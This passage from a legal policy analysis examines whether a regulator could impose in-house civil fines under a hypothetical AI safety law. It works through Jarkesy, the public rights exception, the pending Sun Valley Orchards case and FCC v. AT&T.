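Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, argued in dissent that the Court should first have asked whether Article III allows Congress to give the claim to an agency. If it does, she wrote, the Seventh Amendment does not separately require a jury, because the jury right applies only to a "suit," meaning a proceeding in court.

In her view, when the government acts as sovereign to enforce a duty that Congress created, the claim belongs to the public. Article III then allows an agency to decide it, subject to later review by a court. She traced this rule from 1856, through a 1909 decision upholding fines that customs officials imposed on a steamship company, to *Atlas Roofing* (1977), in which the Court unanimously upheld agency fines for unsafe workplaces.

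Sotomayor thought *Tull* was irrelevant because the government had sued Tull in federal court, and a footnote in *Tull* states that the Seventh Amendment does not apply to administrative proceedings. She also objected that the majority gave the remedy too much weight. Fines for unsafe workplaces punish and deter too, so if the remedy nearly settles the matter, *Atlas Roofing* must be wrong, yet the majority did not overrule it. Roberts answered that *Atlas Roofing* concerned duties unknown to the common law, and that neither the government bringing the case nor the efficiency of agencies is enough to remove the right to a jury. His answer explains why Jarkesy won, but not how much a new duty must differ from a common-law claim before Congress can give it to an agency, which matters most for a capability threshold.

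Sotomayor warned that the ruling threatened more than 200 statutes under which agencies impose civil penalties. That count dates from 1986, and she cited evidence that Congress has since passed such laws at least as fast, so the number is probably higher now. But the count includes all such laws, however little they resemble a common-law claim, so it does not show how many of them courts will strike down. Some agencies, including the one that hears workplace-safety cases, can seek penalties only in-house. If they lost that power, they could not fine anyone until Congress passed a new law.

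The decision had little practical effect on the SEC. The Congressional Research Service noted in September 2024 that the agency had already been avoiding in-house cases while it waited for the courts to rule, and that its enforcement would probably look much as it did before 2010. The Service also observed that the Court's wording did not limit the decision to the SEC.

Sotomayor objected in part that Congress had relied on the Court's earlier rulings when it wrote the older statutes. That objection would not apply to an AI law passed today. The disagreement between the justices also would not affect the FRONTIER Act's ordinary fines, because Sotomayor accepted that a defendant can have a jury decide liability when the government sues for a civil penalty in a district court.

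## When an agency may still decide: the public rights exception

Even if the $40 million fine is a punishment, the agency can decide the case itself if the dispute falls within the public rights exception. Much of the argument would probably be about this exception, because a rule about what an AI model can do has no common-law counterpart as obvious as fraud was in Jarkesy's case.

### The historic categories

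The exception goes back to *Murray's Lessee v. Hoboken Land & Improvement Co.* (1856). A customs collector in New York had kept money that belonged to the Treasury. Treasury officials worked out what he owed and had his land seized without suing him, and the Supreme Court held that they could. The Court has since accepted agency decisions in several other areas. The Congressional Research Service lists revenue collection, foreign commerce, immigration, tribal relations, public lands, public benefits and patents.

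Historically, Congress and the executive could have settled such matters without any court. The Department of Labor's *Brief for the Petitioners* (2026), filed in a Supreme Court case about farm workers, sorts them into two overlapping groups. Some concern rights of the whole community, such as the right to control the border or collect taxes. Others concern privileges, which are benefits the government may grant or withhold, such as a patent or a pension. On this view, someone who accepts a privilege also accepts its conditions, which can include having an agency settle disputes about it.

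Officials have long imposed fines in these areas. In 1818 Congress let customs appraisers penalise importers who undervalued their goods. In *Oceanic Steam Navigation Co. v. Stranahan* (1909), which Justice Sotomayor relied on in *Jarkesy*, the Court upheld fines on steamship companies that brought in immigrants with contagious diseases that a competent medical examination would have detected. The charge was close to a claim of negligence, but the companies got no jury.

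In *Jarkesy*, Chief Justice Roberts treated the exception as narrow. He pointed out that it has no basis in the Constitution's text and warned that courts must apply it with care, or it would displace the general rule. AI is not among the accepted categories. To defend an in-house fine under an AI law, the government would have to fit the law into one of those categories or rely on *Atlas Roofing* to show that Congress can create new public rights.

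### *Atlas Roofing* and *Granfinanciera*

*Atlas Roofing Co. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977) concerned two employers that had each lost a worker in an accident. The rules at issue required employers to secure covers over roof openings so that nobody could knock them out of place, and to shore up or slope the sides of trenches in soft ground. Labor Department officials proposed fines of $600 and $7,500, and an agency decided the cases.

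The Court held that Congress may create a new duty, let the government enforce it with fines, and have an agency decide the cases without a jury. Congress had concluded that existing remedies, mainly lawsuits after someone was hurt, did too little to prevent accidents. The dead workers' families might have had ordinary negligence claims, but the government's case was not a negligence claim, because an employer broke the rule by leaving the hole badly covered even if nobody fell.

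The Court limited the exception in *Granfinanciera v. Nordberg* (1989). A bankruptcy trustee, who gathers a bankrupt company's assets for its creditors, sued two firms that had allegedly received $1.7 million from the company without giving fair value for it. Congress had let bankruptcy judges, who have no life tenure, decide such claims without a jury. The Court held that the firms were entitled to a jury. English courts of law had heard suits to undo such transfers, and Congress could not take away the jury by relabelling an old claim and moving it to a new tribunal.

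In *Jarkesy*, Roberts treated securities fraud like the claim in *Granfinanciera*. He distinguished the workplace rules in *Atlas Roofing* because they resembled "a detailed building code" and brought "no common law soil with them". The first phrase is about how specific a rule is, and the second is about where it came from. The difference did not matter for roof covers and trenches, because those rules were both specific and new. It could matter for AI, where a threshold such as "can automate AI research" is new but not specific. *Jarkesy* does not settle whether newness alone is enough for the public rights exception to apply.

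### Two tests in the courts of appeals

Since *Jarkesy*, appeals courts have disagreed about how to decide whether a civil penalty case involves public rights. Some ask whether Congress repackaged a common-law claim. They compare the conduct the law targets, the terms it uses and the legal principles behind it with those of that claim. If these differ enough, an agency may decide the case.

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, used this test in *Axalta Coating Systems v. Federal Aviation Administration*. The agency had fined Axalta in-house under rules on shipping hazardous materials, such as flammable paint, by air. The court could not distinguish the case from *Atlas Roofing* because the rules were technical instructions with no common-law background.

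In *Sligo Creek Center v. Department of Health and Human Services*, the Fourth Circuit likewise upheld in-house fines on nursing homes that broke federal health and safety rules. The judges noted that the rules apply only to homes that choose to take part in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. They also reasoned that a common-law plaintiff had to prove actual harm as well as a legal wrong, while the department could fine a home even when no resident had been harmed or was in immediate danger. This second reason is weaker than it looks, because the SEC did not have to prove harm to investors either, and Jarkesy still won.

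The government lost under the same test in *Sun Valley Orchards v. Department of Labor*, which the Third Circuit decided in July 2025. The Labor Department had penalised a New Jersey farm that hired foreign workers on temporary visas. Among other things, the farm had failed to provide the kitchen access described in its job order, which also serves as its contract with the workers. The judges therefore thought the case resembled a suit for breach of contract. They accepted that immigration is a matter of public rights, but held that rules on hours, housing, cooking and transport belong to employment law.

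This is hard to reconcile with *Axalta*. Some of the farm's violations concerned minimum standards for housing and vehicles, and a rule that a bunkhouse must have hot water closely resembles a building code. The deciding factor was that the standards also appeared in a contract. If that is the principle, an AI agency would weaken its claim to decide cases in-house by enforcing its rules through agreements with developers instead of regulations.

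Other courts ask whether the type of enforcement action has long been a matter for the executive. In *Ortega v. Office of the Comptroller of the Currency*, two bank officers challenged in-house penalties for "unsafe or unsound" banking and for breaching their fiduciary duties of loyalty and care to the bank. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for the agency. It examined the major banking statutes and Supreme Court cases going back to 1903, and concluded that regulation of nationally chartered and federally insured banks had long belonged to Congress and the executive.

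The Seventh Circuit reached the same result in *Bonan v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation*, which involved a bank's board member, but it drew on both tests. The court asked whether the banking standards corresponded to private claims that courts heard at the founding. It traced "unsafe or unsound" to nineteenth-century state banking laws rather than the common law. Courts of equity did enforce fiduciary duties at the founding, but apparently not against bank directors.

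The government lost under the historical test in *Texas Tobacco Barn v. Department of Health and Human Services*. The department had fined a shop in-house for selling flavoured vapes without federal authorisation. The Fifth Circuit compared the case to old common-law actions against people who sold bad food or wine, or who cheated customers by overstating the quality of their goods. The government argued that Congress had created a new, comprehensive scheme for tobacco products, unknown to the common law. The court rejected that argument and held that the government had not shown that public health violations were historically a matter for the executive and Congress alone.

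A court that looks for a repackaged common-law claim will probably let an agency enforce a wholly new duty, while a court that looks for historical pedigree will count the lack of history against the government. An AI threshold is a very new kind of legal duty, so the choice of test could decide the case. If the statute let a developer appeal wherever it does business, a company with a Texas office would have good reason to file in the Fifth Circuit.

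Even there, the government would still have a chance, because *Atlas Roofing* still binds every lower court. In *Intuit v. FTC*, a 2026 case about an order rather than a fine, the Fifth Circuit contrasted a blanket ban on unfair or deceptive practices with the detailed workplace rules in *Atlas Roofing*. That contrast suggests a precise AI rule would fare better than a vague one.

### *Sun Valley* at the Supreme Court

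The Supreme Court can resolve some of this in *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards*. In 2015 the farm hired 96 foreign workers through the H-2A visa programme, which admits temporary farm workers when too few Americans are available. They worked alongside 51 domestic workers. According to the Department of Labor, the job posting promised free use of a kitchen, but the workers had to pay $75 to $80 a week for meals out of wages of $451.60. The department also found that the farm had pushed out 19 workers after about a month, and that its housing and buses fell below the required standards.

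The owners dispute this account in Reason's *The Government Fined This Farm Over $550,000* (2025), saying that a contractor filled in the application wrongly, that the meal plan itself was legal, and that the 19 workers left because picking asparagus was too hard. An ALJ changed some of the department's findings and upheld others. The farm owed $211,800 in civil penalties and $344,945.80 in back wages, or about $557,000 in total. By Reason's figures, the meal plan accounted for nearly three-fifths of that.

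The farm lost before the department's review board and in a federal district court, then won in the Third Circuit. Judge Thomas Hardiman accepted that agency tribunals may still hear some actions under the visa programme, but denied that this gave the department "carte blanche" to decide all violations there, as quoted in Legal Newsline's *SCOTUS will decide if Labor Dept. acts as judge and jury*.

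The docket in the Supreme Court's *Department of Labor, et al., Petitioners v. Sun Valley Orchards, LLC* (2026) lists two questions. The first is whether Article III bars the department from deciding cases in which it seeks money from employers who break the visa programme's employment terms. The second is whether the visa statute gives the department that power.

The second question depends on the wording of the statute, which authorises the Secretary of Labor to take actions "including imposing appropriate penalties and seeking appropriate injunctive relief". The government argues that an official imposes a penalty himself but has to seek an injunction from a court, and that the securities statutes in *Jarkesy* used "impose" in the same way. The California Farm Bureau's *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards* gives the opposing view that Congress never allowed the department to create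 its own court system and issue final orders.

If the justices agree with the farm about the statute, they may not decide the constitutional question. Congress could avoid the same dispute over an AI law by stating in the law which body hears the case. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act may not have done so.

On the constitutional question, the government argues that the visa programme falls within both of its groups of public rights, because the United States has a sovereign right to decide on what terms foreigners enter, and a farm that may bring them in enjoys a privilege. Besides *Oceanic Steam*, it relies on *Lloyd Sabaudo v. Elting* (1932), in which officials could fine a shipping line and also make it surrender the fares of passengers it should not have carried. The government compares those fares to the back wages. It replies that the case's resemblance to a contract claim does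 not matter once the case falls within a historic category. Officials could penalise government contractors for breaking their contracts as early as 1889.

The AFL-CIO (2026), a federation of American trade unions, adds that employers who apply to the programme agree to let the executive enforce its conditions. The Constitutional Accountability Center (2026), a legal advocacy group, argues that Congress may use agencies in areas that the government alone controls, where nobody has a vested right to take part.

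The farm's supporters say that the public rights category would have no limit if it covered everything connected with immigration. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *Farm Owners Accused of Labor Violations Have the Right* that work contracts plainly belong to the common law, and that the government cannot make employers give up access to a court as a condition of joining the programme. The Pacific Legal Foundation (2026) wants the government to justify agency adjudication separately for each claim. The New Civil Liberties Alliance goes furthest, asking the Court in *NCLA to SCOTUS* (2026) to send regulatory enforcement cases in general to Article III courts.

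The justices heard the case on 10 November 2026, and press accounts describe a divided Court. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *U.S. Supreme Court appears split on migrant labor dispute*, Justice Thomas told Sarah Harris, the government's lawyer, that she could not rely on immigration to justify the department's power. Chief Justice Roberts suggested that she was stretching a broad authority beyond the reason for it. Justice Kagan sided with the government on this point and described the employment terms as conditions of the workers' admission.

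Kagan also asked Harris why the government should not go to court every time. KJZZ's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* reports that Harris said this would be "catastrophic" because the government lacks the resources and would enforce the law far less. She called a ruling that all civil penalties belong in court "the nuclear option" and named Medicare, Medicaid and federal student loans among the programmes it would disrupt.

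The farm's lawyer, Robert Johnson, also faced hard questions. Justice Sotomayor asked about an employer who breaks the contract by sending a farm worker to a factory, and seemed amazed that an agency could not decide such a case. Johnson replied that her example involved a false statement to the government, while his client's case was about a contract. Justice Kavanaugh thought Johnson's position was "at war with clarity", and Justice Alito said it would lead to a "hodge-podge opinion".

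As of 21 November the Court had not ruled. Fritze (2026), in *Supreme Court takes up appeal from Trump administration over living conditions*, expected a decision in mid-2027. An AI agency could learn very little from a government win based on immigration alone. If the Court instead held that an agency may enforce the conditions of any government privilege, Congress would have a reason to write AI rules as conditions of a licence. If the farm wins, the Court might say only that this claim is too close to breach of contract, which would leave *Axalta* standing. Or it might require a historical pedigree, which would make almost any in-house fine for a new AI duty hard to defend.

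### Four AI violations under the two tests

Suppose Congress adds four duties to the example regime and lets the Commerce office fine developers in-house for breaking them. The table gives the likely result under each test if *Sun Valley* does not change the law. No court has considered any of these violations, so the results are inferences from the cases above.

| Violation | Closest common-law claim | If courts look for a repackaged claim | If courts look for historical pedigree |
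|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without notifying the office | None | The office can probably fine | Doubtful |
| Leaving out a security control that a regulation prescribes | None, though a victim of theft might sue for negligence | The office can probably fine | Doubtful, with *Atlas Roofing* as the government's best argument |
| Failing to take "reasonable care" to protect a model from theft | Negligence | The government probably has to sue | The government probably has to sue |
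| Lying to the office about test results | Fraud | The government probably has to sue | The government almost certainly has to sue |

**Exceeding a compute threshold without notice.** A developer that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and does not notify the office has injured nobody. It had no duty to give notice until Congress created one, and the only facts to establish are how much computing it used and whether it gave notice. The developer might argue that its silence resembles fraud, but the common law rarely required people to volunteer information to strangers.

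A regulation might require developers to encrypt model weights and to have two employees approve every copy. A developer would break it by letting one engineer copy the weights alone, even if nobody stole them. Like the roof-cover rule in *Atlas Roofing* and the paint rules in *Axalta*, this regulation sets out how to handle a dangerous thing safely. If thieves did take the weights, a customer who suffered a loss might sue for negligence, but the families in *Atlas Roofing* might have done so too, and the Court still allowed the agency to impose penalties.

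*Texas Tobacco Barn* shows how a developer could use the pedigree test to attack even rules like these. Selling a vape without federal authorisation is a regulatory offence, yet the Fifth Circuit traced it to old cases about bad wine. Nearly every safety rule has a common-law precedent at that level of generality. A developer could argue that the encryption rule enforces an old duty to keep dangerous things under control. It could also cite *Tull*, in which the government itself compared a penalty for filling wetlands to a public nuisance suit. The government's best reply is that the same reasoning would have given the company in *Atlas Roofing* a jury.

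**Failing to take reasonable care.** Here Congress would have borrowed the standard courts use in negligence cases. California's legislature used these words in SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Courts could interpret the phrase using two centuries of case law, just as they drew on existing case law to interpret "fraud" in the securities statutes. A fact-finder would also have to decide what a sensible developer would have done, which is the kind of judgment juries make every day.

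The government would answer that a negligence plaintiff must prove harm and the office need not. The argument worked for the nursing-home rules in *Sligo Creek*, but those rules were detailed and applied only to Medicare providers. *Oceanic Steam* is more useful to the government because it let officials fine a shipping company for a medical check that fell below the standard of a competent doctor. But that case depended on the power to control immigration, which does not cover a data centre in Virginia.

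**Lying about test results.** Suppose a developer's tests show that its model can run AI experiments without help, but the developer reports that it cannot. The office would have to prove that the statement was false and important, and probably that the developer knew it was false. Those are the main elements of fraud, and the regulator in *Jarkesy* also fined people for false statements. Here the lie was to the government and not to investors. Johnson's answer to Sotomayor hints that this difference could matter, because it treats false statements to officials as something other than a contract dispute. An agency that polices one of the historic categories can punish such lies itself, as customs appraisers did when importers undervalued their goods, but an AI office outside those categories probably could not.

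A drafter might try to avoid the fraud comparison by penalising any inaccurate report, whether or not the developer knew about the error, so that the duty looks like bookkeeping. That rule is sensible for small fines, but a $40 million penalty for an innocent slip would be hard to justify, and a court could conclude that the office was really punishing a lie. The office would also be tempted to charge a lie as a missing notice to keep the case in-house, but changing the label would not protect the case from challenge.

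The violation in the original example, disobeying an order to stop training, does not match any of the four. No common-law court punished anything like that, which helps the government under the repackaging test. But the threshold is much less detailed than a building code. The office's best precedent may be *Bonan*, which the agency won even though "unsafe or unsound" banking was at least as vague a standard as "can automate AI research". Banks, however, need a federal charter or federal insurance, and the developer needs neither.

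### Export controls and licences

Congress could improve the government's chances by tying an AI rule to one of the historic categories, most obviously foreign commerce. The Commerce Department already fines exporters in-house under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The maximum fine per violation is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and the exporter can have a hearing on the record. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate settled for $300 million over sales to the Chinese company Huawei, so no court ruled on whether it could have had a jury. The Department of Labor cites the export statute in the part of its brief about the disruption that a loss in *Sun Valley* would cause.

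In January 2025 Commerce issued an export control rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May, just before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule. Congress could instead require a licence based on a model's capabilities rather than its training compute. The office would find that a model had crossed the capability threshold, and a developer who then sent the weights abroad without a licence would face an in-house fine. This is probably the safest way to attach a punitive fine to a capability finding without a jury.

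The foreign commerce argument has two weak points. First, the old cases that the government cites are mostly about imports, so a court that requires historical support may want better evidence that officials also fined exporters on their own authority. Second, the category ends roughly at the border. Export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, which matters to laboratories that employ many foreign researchers. But an order to stop training in Texas does not regulate foreign commerce just because an export statute authorizes it. The Third Circuit rejected a similar argument when it distinguished the regulation of kitchens and bunkhouses from immigration, and Roberts's question to Harris suggests that he has the same concern.

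A licence condition is less certain. The government's brief counts licences among the privileges whose conditions an agency may enforce. It cites *Thomas v. Union Carbide* (1985), which let Congress send pesticide makers' disputes over payment for safety data to binding arbitration as a condition of registering their products. A statute could require developers to get a licence before training or releasing any model above a threshold, and to agree to agency fines when they apply for the licence.

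People have been free to train AI models on their own computers without permission. A patent or a Medicare contract exists only because the government offers it, while a training licence would restore a freedom that Congress had just taken away. If such a licence counted as a privilege, Congress could turn any business into a matter of public rights by requiring a licence for it, and *Jarkesy* would protect only people in unlicensed trades. *Ortega* shows that a court may accept in-house fines in a licensed industry, but the Fifth Circuit relied on the long history of federal control over banks, and AI has no such history.

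The argument is much stronger when the developer receives something it could do without. Congress might offer computing time at the national laboratories, a lease on federal land for a data centre, or protection from certain lawsuits. In return, the developer would have to follow security rules and let the office fine it for breaches. Benefits and public lands are historic categories of public rights, and the developer could refuse the deal. Cato's objection to unconstitutional conditions would still apply, though with less force than for a farm that depends on foreign workers. However, the developers that most worry the office might be rich enough to decline.

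Even if a licensing agency could not fine a company, it might be able to revoke its licence. The Third Circuit thought the Labor Department could use its own proceedings to bar Sun Valley from the visa programme, but not to collect the money. For a company that earns billions of dollars from one model, losing permission to sell it would cost far more than $40 million.

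## Fines that bind only after a jury trial: FCC v. AT&T

Congress can avoid the public rights question by letting an agency propose a fine that nobody has to pay until the government wins a jury trial. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies and broadcasters, fines companies this way. On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld its procedure 8–1 in *FCC v. AT&T*. An AI office could copy the procedure, but a jury might disagree with the office about what a model can do.

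### From notice to trial

Under section 503 of the Communications Act of 1934 (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Penal Provisions; Forfeitures*, 2023), the FCC can seek a "forfeiture", or civil penalty, from anyone who wilfully or repeatedly breaks the Act or the FCC's rules and orders. The FCC sets the amount by weighing factors such as culpability, past offences and ability to pay. The SEC's penalties in *Jarkesy* depended on similar ones, so an FCC forfeiture almost certainly counts as punishment too.

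The FCC starts by sending the company a notice of apparent liability, which must name each rule the company seems to have broken and state the facts. The company can reply in writing. The FCC then drops the case or issues a forfeiture order for a specific sum, without involving an ALJ.

A company that the FCC orders to pay a fine can pay it and ask a federal court of appeals to overturn the order. That court has no jury, works from the FCC's written record and defers to the FCC on the facts. The company can instead refuse to pay, and the FCC may then refer the matter to the Justice Department, which has five years to sue in a district court and may choose not to. If it sues, section 504 gives the company a *de novo* trial, and the company can ask for a jury.

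Section 503 also allows a more formal process, with a hearing before an ALJ or the commissioners. If the company loses and doesn't pay, the Attorney General sues, and the court may not review whether the order was valid. The FCC does not use this process, and the Supreme Court did not rule on it. The bar on review is very similar to the FRONTIER Act's clause on final emergency orders, so the *AT&T* decision gives that clause little support.

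### Four fines and a split among the courts

Until 2019 the big mobile carriers sold their customers' location data through intermediaries to companies offering services such as roadside assistance. One buyer, Securus, helped police locate phones. Officers were supposed to upload a warrant or similar authorisation, but in 2018 news reports revealed that a Missouri sheriff had obtained locations by uploading irrelevant documents. The FCC concluded that the carriers had not taken reasonable steps to protect the data.

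The FCC sent its notices in February 2020 and issued its orders on 29 April 2024. The fines were more than $80 million for T-Mobile, more than $57 million for AT&T, almost $47 million for Verizon and more than $12 million for Sprint, which had by then merged with T-Mobile (FCC, 2024). The FCC had reduced the T-Mobile and Verizon fines after reading the companies' replies. It cannot raise a fine after the notice.

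All the carriers paid their fines and appealed, which meant giving up a jury trial. The Fifth Circuit ruled for AT&T because, by the time any jury could hear the case, the FCC would already have found the facts, interpreted the law and imposed the punishment. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the T-Mobile and Sprint fines in August 2025. The next month, the Second Circuit ruled against Verizon in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2025). It disagreed with the Fifth Circuit, reasoning that the order did not by itself make Verizon pay anything.

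### Why the Supreme Court sided with the FCC

Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority. According to the Supreme Court's *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), the Seventh Amendment does not fix the stage at which a jury must hear a dispute. It requires only that a party can insist on a jury deciding the facts before anyone conclusively settles its legal obligations. Four features of the FCC's procedure met that requirement:

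- The FCC has no power to collect. It cannot seize a company's assets or put a lien on its property.
- The company owes no interest and no penalty for refusing to pay.
- The FCC may not hold an unpaid order against the company in other FCC proceedings.
- The FCC's findings have no weight at the trial, which proceeds as if the FCC had never found any facts.

The first three features persuaded the Court that an FCC order creates no duty to pay, and the fourth persuaded it that the order settles no facts. The SEC's penalties against Jarkesy did create a duty to pay and did settle the facts. The SEC could take money from a person's wages or tax refund, and if it went to court to enforce a penalty, no jury considered whether the person had broken the law.

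The carriers pointed to the Act's wording, under which the FCC "determines" liability and "imposes" a penalty. Roberts thought such words meant little apart from the rest of the statute. The government relies heavily on the word "impose" in *Sun Valley*, so the drafters of an AI law should state whether the developer has to pay before a trial.

When the FCC asked the Fifth Circuit to rehear the case, it also argued that fining a licensed carrier was a matter of public rights (FCC 2025). The Supreme Court upheld the procedure without relying on that argument. An AI office could therefore use the same procedure even if the farm wins *Sun Valley*, because a life-tenured judge and a jury would decide whether the developer had to pay.

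Other agencies have similar powers under at least eleven other statutes, according to a court filing cited in the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). Under one of them, a hydropower operator fined by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has 60 days to pay. If the operator refuses, the commission can sue, and the court reviews the law and the facts *de novo*. Some companies have also challenged that procedure. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* predicts that they will almost certainly lose after *AT&T*, though its writer works for an organisation that filed a brief supporting the FCC.

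Roberts stressed that the only legal effect of an FCC forfeiture order is to let the Justice Department sue, whereas in the example regime the Commerce office's capability finding would also trigger reporting and security duties. The developer could therefore argue that the finding settles its legal obligations before any jury sits. The government would answer that these duties are not a demand for money, and that the Seventh Amendment covers only suits worth more than twenty dollars. That answer is probably enough to meet the Seventh Amendment objection, though not the separate Article III objection. Congress could make the fine less open to challenge by having the office issue the finding and the notice of a fine as separate documents, so that the fine never depends on a decision the developer could no longer contest.

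### Did the carriers really have a choice?

The carriers also relied on the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which stops the government from pressuring people into giving up their rights. If they paid, they were sure to get a hearing in an appeals court, but without a jury, and if they refused, they might wait five years for a suit that never came. AT&T and Verizon (2026) told the Court that a carrier suffers "serious practical and reputational harms" in the meantime. They also did not want to defy the agency that regulates most of what they do.

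The Court reasoned that the jury right attaches only to a suit, and the only suit in this procedure is the one the Justice Department brings. A company that the department never sues cannot complain about missing a jury trial, just as a criminal defendant cannot if the prosecutor drops the charges. The Court also thought the pressure to pay was too weak to count as coercion. The FCC cannot use an unpaid order against a company, and if it relies on the same facts in a later case, the company can dispute them again. Criminal defendants may have to choose between pleading guilty and risking a longer sentence at trial, so the Court did not think possible harm to a company's reputation was too great a burden on its right to a jury.

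The comparison with dropped charges is imperfect because a prosecutor who drops a case leaves no official ruling that the defendant committed the crime, whereas the FCC publishes an order finding that the company broke the law. Furchtgott-Roth, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, objects that the decision leaves companies without recourse against such a finding. A company can still pay and appeal, but then it gives up a jury trial. For an AI developer, a published finding that its model can automate AI research could alarm customers and insurers or impress investors, but under *AT&T* neither effect would entitle the developer to a jury.

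Justice Thomas, the only dissenter, agreed with the majority about what the law requires from now on. He objected that the carriers had paid more than $100 million under a different understanding of the law. The FCC wrote in its order that AT&T "IS LIABLE FOR A MONETARY FORFEITURE" and that payment "shall be made" within 30 days. It also claimed at the time that it did not need a jury. Before *AT&T*, several courts had refused to let companies contest the FCC's legal conclusions at trial, and no carrier had had a jury trial in one of these suits. Thomas would have given the carriers a chance to respond to the orders with a correct understanding of the law.

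The majority did not decide whether the FCC had misled the carriers into paying or whether they could get a refund. In its *Petition for Rehearing* (2026), Verizon asked the Court to send its case back to the Second Circuit so that Verizon could raise the point there. The Supreme Court's formal judgment, *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission, et al* (2026), affirms the Second Circuit's ruling without sending the case back. At oral argument the government's lawyer accepted that the government cannot mislead someone into giving up a jury trial. An AI office should therefore state in every notice that the developer does not have to pay before a trial.

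### What this means for a developer that refuses to pay

Companies are now more likely to refuse to pay. But *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, concludes that the FCC keeps considerable leverage because it can put a company through a long investigation and publish detailed findings against it. A trial is expensive, and many companies would rather settle.

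That leverage is probably weaker against a large AI developer. The FCC decides on licences and mergers that carriers need, but the office in the example regime has no comparable power unless Congress adds a licence. The developer in the example could refuse to pay the $40 million fine and owe no interest. If it paid after five years of 3% annual inflation, the fine would cost it about $34.5 million in today's money.

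The Justice Department might also decide not to sue. The department answers to the President, and a President who opposes AI rules could leave the office's fines uncollected without repealing them. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could let an agency file its own suits. Even then, the President might still control the agency.

Delay is a bigger problem for evidence about AI models than for evidence about phone records. If the Justice Department sued in the fifth year, a jury might have to decide what a model could do in 2027 after the developer had deleted it. Test scores also depend on the prompts, tools and computing time that testers give a model, so a jury would learn little from a score alone. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to preserve evidence broadly while the agency is still investigating, because a jury may care about different things than the agency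 does. An AI law could require the developer to keep the model's weights, and the office to keep complete records of its tests, until the deadline for suing has passed.

### How much a capability finding counts at trial

Congress does not have to copy the FCC's rule that the agency's findings carry no weight. The table lists alternatives that the Supreme Court has accepted in other settings. No court has applied any of them to a capability finding.

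| Weight of the earlier finding | Supreme Court precedent | Effect on the jury in the example |
|---|---|---|
| None | *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) | The government proves from scratch that the model crossed the threshold |
| One piece of evidence among others | *Chandler v. Roudebush* (1976) | The jury hears about the finding and can reject it |
| Enough to win unless the developer answers it | *Meeker v. Lehigh Valley Railroad* (1915) | The developer needs its own evidence, and the jury weighs both sides |
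| Binding | *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979); *B&B Hardware v. Hargis* (2015) | The judge treats the crossing as settled, and the jury decides only what is left |

In *Chandler*, a federal employee's job discrimination case, the Court noted that a party may put an agency's earlier findings in evidence even at a *de novo* trial. The Federal Rules of Evidence also exempt the findings of official investigations from the hearsay ban in civil cases, unless they seem untrustworthy. The Commerce office might therefore be able to show the jury its finding. The developer would object that jurors would simply trust the government's conclusion, and a judge could exclude the finding if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value as evidence. In *AT&T* the government accepted that the FCC's findings get no "special weight" later, but that does not prevent a jury from hearing about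 them.

**Prima facie evidence.** *Meeker* concerned a railway rate law that let a federal commission order a railroad to repay customers it had overcharged, but a customer could collect only by winning a jury trial. At trial the commission's report was prima facie evidence, meaning enough to support a verdict if the other side didn't rebut it. The Court upheld the law because the railroad could still contest every issue. In *Ex parte Peterson* (1920) it approved the same arrangement for a court-appointed auditor's report on disputed coal deliveries. Roberts relied on both cases in *AT&T*, so Congress could probably make an agency's finding about AI capabilities prima facie evidence too.

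Prima facie status would help the government most if a developer refused to produce its own evidence. A developer with a serious case would have its own test results and expert witnesses, and the jury would have to weigh them against the government's evidence.

Courts normally do not let someone reargue an issue that they have already fully argued and lost, a rule called issue preclusion. In *Parklane*, a shareholder sued a hosiery company for damages, claiming that it had sent shareholders a misleading statement before a merger. Such a claim would ordinarily go to a jury. Before the trial, a judge sitting without a jury ruled for the SEC in its own suit over the same statement. The Supreme Court held that the company could not dispute again whether the statement was misleading, and that this did not violate the Seventh Amendment.

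The government could try to use *Parklane* against an AI developer by first suing only for an order to stop training. If it won before a judge, it could later sue for a fine and treat the judge's capability finding as settled. If it sought both remedies in one suit, the developer would get a jury on the capability issue under *Tull*. Courts generally bar a party from splitting one claim between two suits, but that rule might not protect a developer that kept training after the first judgment, because each later day could be a new violation.

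*B&B Hardware* extended preclusion to an agency's finding. Two makers of metal fasteners sold products under the names Sealtight and Sealtite. A board in the Patent and Trademark Office found the names confusingly similar and refused to register Sealtite. In a separate infringement suit, a jury found that confusion was unlikely. The Supreme Court held that the board's finding could bind the court in that suit if the usual conditions for preclusion were met and Congress had not indicated otherwise. Sealtite's maker had raised the Seventh Amendment only as a reason to read the trademark statute narrowly, and the Court, citing *Parklane*, was not persuaded.

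An AI law that did not say whether an agency's capability finding binds a later court would therefore create a risk for the developer. Suppose the developer argues at a full Commerce Department hearing that its model cannot choose which experiments to run, and loses. When the government later sues for the fine, it could cite *B&B Hardware* and ask the judge to treat the point as settled. The developer would reply that the agency alone would then decide the key fact, as in *Jarkesy*, and it should probably win that argument. A life-tenured judge made the finding in *Parklane*, and *B&B Hardware* was a dispute between two companies, not a government suit to collect a punitive fine based on its own finding. But Roberts did not discuss either case in *AT&T*, so a lower court would have to reconcile them with it. Congress could prevent the dispute by using the words "trial de novo", as it did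 in section 504.

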